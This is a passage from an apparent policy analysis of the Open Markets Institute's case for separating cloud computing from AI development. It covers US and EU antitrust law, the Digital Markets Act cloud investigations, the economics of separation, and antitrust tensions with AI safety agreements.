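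OpenAI is a separate company from Microsoft, so whether a separation rule would apply to Microsoft's stake in it depends on how large a shareholding counts as ownership. That stake fell from reportedly almost half to about 27 per cent when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Von Thun and Hanley explain that control under EU merger law usually requires at least half of the voting rights, while the British authority associates stakes of 25 per cent or more with "material influence". A separation rule that used the EU test would probably let Microsoft keep both its cloud and its stake, but the British test would cover a stake of this size.

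A contract can also tie two companies together when neither owns the other. Von Thun and Hanley would address this with common carriage, the traditional legal form of a non-discrimination rule. They say it would "effectively nullify" deals that give a partner exclusive or preferential access to computing power.

Anthropic sells models and applications and relies on suppliers for much of its computing. None of the three rules would break it up, but they would affect its suppliers, because the owners of Amazon's and Google's clouds could no longer sell competing models. Amazon and Google might also have to sell their shares in Anthropic, although the founders can already outvote them. Anthropic would still owe the fixed computing payments described in its share listing.

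The rules would also not address the complaint that Anthropic competes, through Claude Code, with companies it supplies, because the 2024 report does not propose separating models from the applications built on them. This gap will matter more if one developer pulls far ahead. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the market more cheaply than several could. That has not happened so far, as eight developers are near the front.

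Nvidia is the hardest case for the institute because it has a larger share of its market than any cloud company has of the cloud market, but most of its business is in one layer. The third rule would stop it from owning a cloud but would not affect its position in chips or its CUDA software. Nvidia could also buy a model developer, because no rule separates chips from models, though merger law might prevent that.

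The same rule would force Google, Amazon and Microsoft to sell or spin off their chip design businesses, which are among Nvidia's most serious competitors. Von Thun and Hanley would reply that chips a cloud company designs for itself do little for anyone else. An independent chip company would have to look for customers everywhere, which could increase competition. But it would lose the guaranteed orders and funding that allowed it to challenge Nvidia. Nobody can be sure which effect would be larger, so a regulator would take a considerable risk by starting with chips.

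### Legal routes to a break-up

The institute said in 2023 that governments should use existing laws first and pass new ones only where strictly necessary. Existing laws mostly allow enforcers to break up a company after it has done something wrong. They contain no general rule against cloud companies selling AI.

In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to monopolise a market or try to. The government must show that the company has monopoly power, which means the power to control prices or exclude competition, and that it gained or kept that power by improper conduct rather than by offering a better product. A court that finds a violation can order a break-up, but its ruling binds only the company that lost. Such cases are also slow. The government's case against Microsoft, filed in the 1990s, took nearly four and a half years from complaint to final judgment.

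Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers and purchases of shares that may substantially lessen competition. It suits the partnerships better because it applies to minority stakes and allows the government to act before harm occurs. In 1957 the Supreme Court used it against the chemical company du Pont, which had bought about 23 per cent of General Motors some forty years earlier. An enforcer could in principle challenge Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, or even Google's 2014 purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind. But section 7 offers little help against a business that a company built itself, as Amazon did with its cloud.

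Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by imposing unfair terms or treating similar customers differently. Under a 2003 EU regulation, the European Commission may impose a structural remedy, such as a break-up, only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. The institute's complaint that companies evade behavioural orders is therefore also a legal argument in Europe, because the more often such orders fail, the more easily the Commission can justify a separation.

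Authorities in Britain, Germany and Italy can use "market investigations" to change a whole market without first proving that anyone broke the law. The Commission considered seeking a similar power but did not pursue it.

American state courts offer another route, because they can declare a company a common carrier. Ohio's attorney general was seeking such a ruling against Google in 2024, and the institute filed a brief in support. A victory would impose a duty of equal treatment on Google but would not make it sell anything.

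A general separation of cloud from AI would therefore need new legislation in both the United States and the EU. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed separation in digital markets, but Ramzanali told The American Prospect that the momentum had not been enough to pass "the laws we need". Von Thun and Hanley say authorities already have many of the powers they need, which is true for individual abuses and partnerships but not for general separation, their most ambitious proposal.

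### What separation might cost

Companies often own several layers because the parts work better together. Engineers who design a chip and a model together can fit each to the other, which saves time and electricity. Von Thun and Hanley see the same practice as a danger, objecting that an owner can optimise its chips for its own cloud. A regulator would find it hard to tell a helpful improvement from one that harms rivals, because a single change can do both.

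The loss might still be modest. The three rules allow one company to design both chips and models, so Google could keep its model builders and chip designers together. Separate companies can also cooperate closely, as Nvidia and TSMC do.

Another objection is that separation could raise prices. When one company with market power supplies another that also has it, each adds its own mark-up, and customers can end up paying more than a single monopolist would charge. Economists call this double marginalisation. Suppose an AI service's only cost is one unit of computing per customer, which costs the cloud company $20 to supply, including a normal return on investment. At $100 nobody buys the service, and each $1 off that price brings in 1,000 customers. If each company sets the price that earns it the most profit, the results are as follows.

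| Arrangement | Cloud's price to AI services | Price to customers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns the cloud and the only AI service | none | $60 | 40,000 |
| Separate cloud, one AI service | $60 | $80 | 20,000 |
| Separate cloud, many competing AI services | $60 | $60 | 40,000 |
| Separate cloud regulated at cost, many competing AI services | $20 | $20 | 80,000 |

Separation does harm in the second row, where one AI service has no competition. If many services compete, they cannot add a mark-up of their own, and the harm disappears. Customers gain only in the last row, when a regulator also holds down the cloud's price. The example simplifies real markets, where the three large clouds compete to some extent. But it supports the institute's view that separation and utility regulation belong together, and it shows that separation alone may not lower prices.

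Paying for new data centres is a more serious problem. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in a year partly because of their large profits from advertising, software and shopping. The institute says the three cloud providers used their other businesses to cover losses while they gained market share. It considers this unfair to competitors, but the practice also helped pay for the data centres. An independent cloud company would have to borrow against its own income, which a price cap would reduce.

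Electricity companies raise large sums under regulation because investors expect a steady return, and long contracts such as Anthropic's would reassure lenders. But cloud companies are riskier borrowers, since their chips go out of date in a few years while a power station lasts for decades. Construction would probably slow. The institute might not mind, since it warned in 2025 against inflating an "unsustainable investment bubble". For anyone who expects demand for AI to keep growing, the delay would be a real drawback, and the institute has not said how large it would be.

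Regulators would also have to decide where each business begins and ends, and lawyers could argue over these definitions for years. If Google sold its cloud but kept the data centres it uses for Gemini, it would obey the rule and still own an enormous amount of computing power. A separated cloud company might want to offer customers a choice of other developers' models, and someone would have to decide whether that was an AI service. An agent that opens applications and carries out tasks on a computer already does some of an operating system's work.

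Von Thun and Hanley reply that behavioural remedies are worse because they are complex to design and monitor, "easy to evade" and soon out of date. They cite the European Commission's dealings with Google and Microsoft. Google largely designed the remedies that ended several of the Commission's investigations into it, and critics then accused it of not complying. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a promise to show Windows users a choice of web browsers.

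These examples justify distrust of promises that a company writes for itself. They are a weaker argument against all behavioural rules, because the institute's own plan for the cloud depends on many such rules. A regulator would have to check prices, contracts, technical standards and stress tests every year, whoever owned the clouds. Separation would make that work easier, since an independent cloud company would gain little by mistreating one AI developer to help another, but the company would still have an incentive to overstate its costs.

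## The case put to US and EU enforcers, and what they did

Since 2023, the Open Markets Institute has tried to persuade US and EU enforcers to act against monopoly power in AI. Some later took steps it had asked for, but in most of these cases they already had the same concerns or had heard the same request from many others.

### Washington from 2023 to 2025

The institute launched *AI in the Public Interest* on 15 November 2023 at an event with the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. The institute's record of the event, *AI and the Public Interest*, lists three American officials among the speakers. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, said that the companies behind large models were becoming less open about their training data. Doha Mekki, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned about companies that welcome regulation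 as long as it isn't antitrust. Ben Wiseman of the FTC joined von Thun on a panel whose suggestions included structural separation. The institute clearly had access to both agencies, but the officials' remarks did not commit either agency to anything.

On 4 December the institute and ten other groups wrote to Lael Brainard, director of the White House's National Economic Council. They called large companies' minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic dangerous to competition, and asked the administration to issue further guidance, invest in public infrastructure and examine structural separation (The Tech Oversight Project, 2023).

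Seven weeks later, in January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC probably didn't need the letter to persuade it, since its staff had warned in June 2023, five months before the institute's report, that control of data, skilled workers and computing power could let a few companies dominate generative AI.

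FTC staff published their findings in January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. They reported that the cloud companies had gained rights to consult with their partners or control some of the partners' decisions, and had required the partners to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud. Some of the cloud companies also received confidential technical and business information. Staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers. The findings support much of the institute's description of the partnerships, but staff accused nobody of breaking the law and left every partnership in place.

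In March 2025 the Open Markets Institute asked the new Republican White House to have the FTC and Justice Department examine AI partnerships and block them if necessary. If a court found a monopoly, the institute wanted the remedies to include selling business lines that cause a serious conflict of interest, "such as cloud". It also asked for limits on large technology companies' share of federal contracts, and for orders to delete algorithms that companies had trained on improperly used data. In a passage that seems written for Republican readers, it warned that cloud companies can silence their customers, and gave the example of Amazon's suspension of Parler, a right-wing social network, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

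The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 and took almost none of this advice on competition. The plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. It did support open models and a national computing resource for researchers, both of which the institute had requested. But a pilot of that resource had been running since early 2024, so the institute deserves little credit for it.

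### The Google cases

The Justice Department's two cases against Google gave the institute its best chance of seeing an American court break up a large technology company. One federal judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, and another found in April 2025 that it had done the same in advertising technology. The institute wrote to the department on 19 November 2024, urging it to break Google's search monopoly. The next day, the department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, so it must have settled its position before the letter arrived.

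The department's first proposal would also have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. No other American enforcement action came as close to the institute's demand that governments reverse such investments. The institute had argued that these deals hold challengers back, but Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would harm it. In March 2025 the department dropped the idea and asked instead that Google notify officials of future AI investments.

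Neither judge ordered a break-up. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in September 2025 that generative AI had changed the course of the proceedings. He thought AI developers were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been for decades, and treated that as a reason for caution. But he worried that Google would use the methods it had used in search to dominate generative AI, so his restrictions on exclusive distribution deals also cover its Gemini assistant.

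In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lynn several weeks after the advertising ruling. Lynn called the remedies "cowardice" and said the judges had "failed the test". He still considered the two findings of illegal monopoly a huge victory because, he said, years in court had kept Google from making takeovers that would have been very disruptive.

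The other guest was Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer who leads a technology policy clinic at Princeton. He blamed the government's lawyers more than the judges. Google had said that separating its systems would be next to impossible, and the government lacked the engineering evidence to counter this. Kshirsagar added that if Gemini rewrites software as well as Google advertises, the separation should not take so long.

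Lynn largely agreed, and said the Justice Department had poorly explained how easy a break-up could be, which he blamed on the disorderly change from Biden's enforcers to Trump's. This explanation is more useful than the charge of cowardice, because a judge who hears only one side's engineers has good reason to hesitate. Anyone who asks a court to separate a cloud business from AI models will face the same problem with much larger systems.

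### How the DMA chooses gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act offers the institute a different route. The Commission can designate a gatekeeper in two ways, one of which uses numerical thresholds. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if one of its core platform services has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can dispute the presumption, as Apple did for its maps and advertising services. In February 2026 the Commission accepted that neither was an important gateway, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

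The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds, after investigating it. It needs this route for cloud computing because the user test suits services that deal directly with the public. If a bank runs its app on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's customer is the bank, even though ten million people may depend on that cloud every day.

Foundation models are not on the list of core platform services, although virtual assistants are, so the Commission cannot designate a company as a gatekeeper for its model alone. To add a category, it would have to investigate and then propose new legislation. It can more easily update the duties of existing gatekeepers through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which Parliament or the member states can veto.

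The institute asked the Commission to use all of these powers. In 2025, during a public consultation on the DMA, the institute's *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act* called on the Commission to designate Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds as soon as possible. It also called for the Commission to designate companies that run assistants and chatbots, such as OpenAI, and to investigate whether foundation models belong on the list.

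The submission recognised that designation would not be enough. Some duties, such as letting customers move their data, could apply to cloud services immediately. Others would need rewriting first, including the bans on self-preferencing and on tying one product to another.

### The cloud investigations

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and a third into whether the Digital Markets Act's duties work for cloud computing. The third was close to what the institute had asked for. But cloud and AI were the most prominent subjects of the consultation, so the institute was one of many groups making this request. SCL's *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within the Digital Markets Act* notes that the Dutch competition authority is helping with all three investigations. That authority had studied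 barriers to switching between clouds well before the institute began its AI campaign, and is a likelier source of the idea than the institute.

The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) announced on 25 June the preliminary view that both clouds should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), although they do not meet the thresholds. The reasons, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026), are that both have large, long-standing groups of customers who find it costly to leave, and that both keep much of the new demand for AI computing within their own businesses. Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission also believes a cloud's AI tools and partnerships are decisive when customers choose a provider. This is close to the institute's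 theory that power in cloud computing and power in AI reinforce each other.

The Commission missed its November target. On 30 November, Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (2026) reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that regulators were set to designate both companies' cloud services. The companies would then have six months to comply, and could be fined up to 10 per cent of worldwide sales for violations, or 20 per cent for repeated ones. Designation would not separate either cloud business from its parent, because the DMA allows break-ups only after systematic violations, normally at least three adverse decisions in eight years.

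Google's cloud is the main omission. *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, the Open Markets Institute's response to the June findings, asked for an investigation of it. Microsoft made a similar complaint, saying that ignoring the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini would tilt the market. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying this, but the point is fair, because rules that restrain only the two largest clouds could help the third-largest more than any small European provider.

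Amazon argued that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud and that further rules could deter investment in Europe. From January 2027, the Data Act bans charges for switching cloud providers, which are one of the institute's oldest complaints. But it doesn't stop a cloud company from favouring its own AI services, so the two laws only partly overlap.

### The April 2026 review

The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026. Megan Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, wrote that the Commission would concentrate on enforcing the existing law rather than expanding it. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, emphasised possible "targeted changes" to cloud companies' duties. The Open Markets Institute complained that the review contained no concrete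 measures on AI.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the Digital Markets Act "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". It also says the Commission will assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants and consider whether to update the duties that apply to AI. The Commission therefore rejected new legislation for the time being but kept the option of a delegated act. It did not commit to investigating foundation models.

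The Commission had a reasonable argument for waiting, because it had only about two years of evidence. Gatekeepers did not have to obey the DMA until March 2024. The institute would answer that two years is a long time in AI, and that the law was supposed to prevent gatekeepers from becoming entrenched. Reports that the Commission was delaying DMA decisions for fear of retaliation by the Trump administration also worried von Thun's office. If those reports are right, a better-argued submission from Brussels campaigners would not have made much difference.

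### Android and the new cloud law

The Commission has moved faster on assistants for mobile phones. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must let other companies' AI services work with Android. It later proposed detailed measures that would give other developers the same access to Android that Google's own AI services have.

The Open Markets Institute endorsed the Commission's draft measures as the minimum necessary and asked for the same rules for Apple's iPhone. The institute didn't originate the measures, but they address the kind of exclusion for which it has the best evidence.

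Google objects, citing privacy and security. The institute calls these concerns overstated and part of a "longstanding playbook" that dominant companies use to protect themselves. That may well describe Google's motives, but the technical concern remains. An assistant that can read messages and operate other applications could do serious damage if its developer were careless or a criminal took control of it. Equal access is compatible with strict security tests if Google's assistant must also pass them and someone other than Google checks the results.

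The institute thinks the Commission has acted at the right moment, while the market for mobile AI is young. But acting early means officials must guess what access AI assistants will need in several years, and detailed rules could suit current products better than later ones. The Commission can reduce this risk by requiring Google to give other assistants whatever access its own gets, instead of listing every feature.

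The EU is also preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's computing capacity. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* made seven requests. Several repeat its older demands on prices and switching. The newer ones include a single marketplace where customers could compare offers of computing power, a duty for providers to report their capacity, and a reserved share of public contracts for smaller suppliers, particularly European ones. The institute still described the act as a proposal in June 2026, so none of these requests had become law through it.

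### Why merger law missed Microsoft's deals

EU merger law applies when one company gains lasting control of another and their sales exceed certain thresholds. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, despite investing billions of dollars in it, so there was no merger to review.

The Commission decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small to meet the thresholds for EU review. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to examine the deal anyway. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about two biotechnology companies, Illumina and Grail, that countries cannot refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission had to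 drop the Inflection case.

This is a real gap in the law, because sales are a poor measure of the importance of a young AI company with talented staff and hardly any customers. But closing it would not guarantee the result the institute wants. The British competition authority had the power to review the Inflection deal and cleared it in 2024.

### Competition and safety

AI companies now want relief from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down. In October 2026 Hanley and a co-author, Rao, called this request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Mekki had warned the institute's audience about much the same tactic three years earlier.

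Even if some companies are insincere, they face a real difficulty. Suppose two developers each want three more months to test a new model. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Each therefore has a reason to release early whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both waited.

An agreement would solve the problem, but the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to delay products looks a lot like a promise to limit output, which courts usually condemn. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

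A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company to avoid any talks about slowing down. The Justice Department can say in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but that does not stop customers from suing for three times their losses. Companies face far less legal risk when they compare testing methods or warn one another about a dangerous flaw than when they agree on release dates, so they don't need a broad exemption before they start talking.

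The institute's programme could make the race worse, because it aims to create more competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to gain speed by giving up safety. In their model, adding teams could increase the danger, especially if taking risks mattered more than skill. The danger also grew when teams knew more about one another's progress, which suggests that badly designed safety talks could backfire.

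The institute told the White House that concentration leaves customers with fewer safe models to choose from and creates single points of failure. Both concerns are reasonable, but customer choice offers little protection against rare disasters, which buyers cannot easily foresee and which may mostly harm other people.

A private agreement to slow down has serious faults. Outsiders would struggle to tell a safety pause from a cartel, and developers who had not signed could carry on. A law requiring every developer to pass the same safety tests would reduce the reward for cutting corners without letting competitors negotiate release dates. Companies would need no antitrust exemption to obey it. It would also fit the institute's general preference for public rules over private power. But one country's law would not bind developers who work and sell elsewhere, so governments would have to cooperate.
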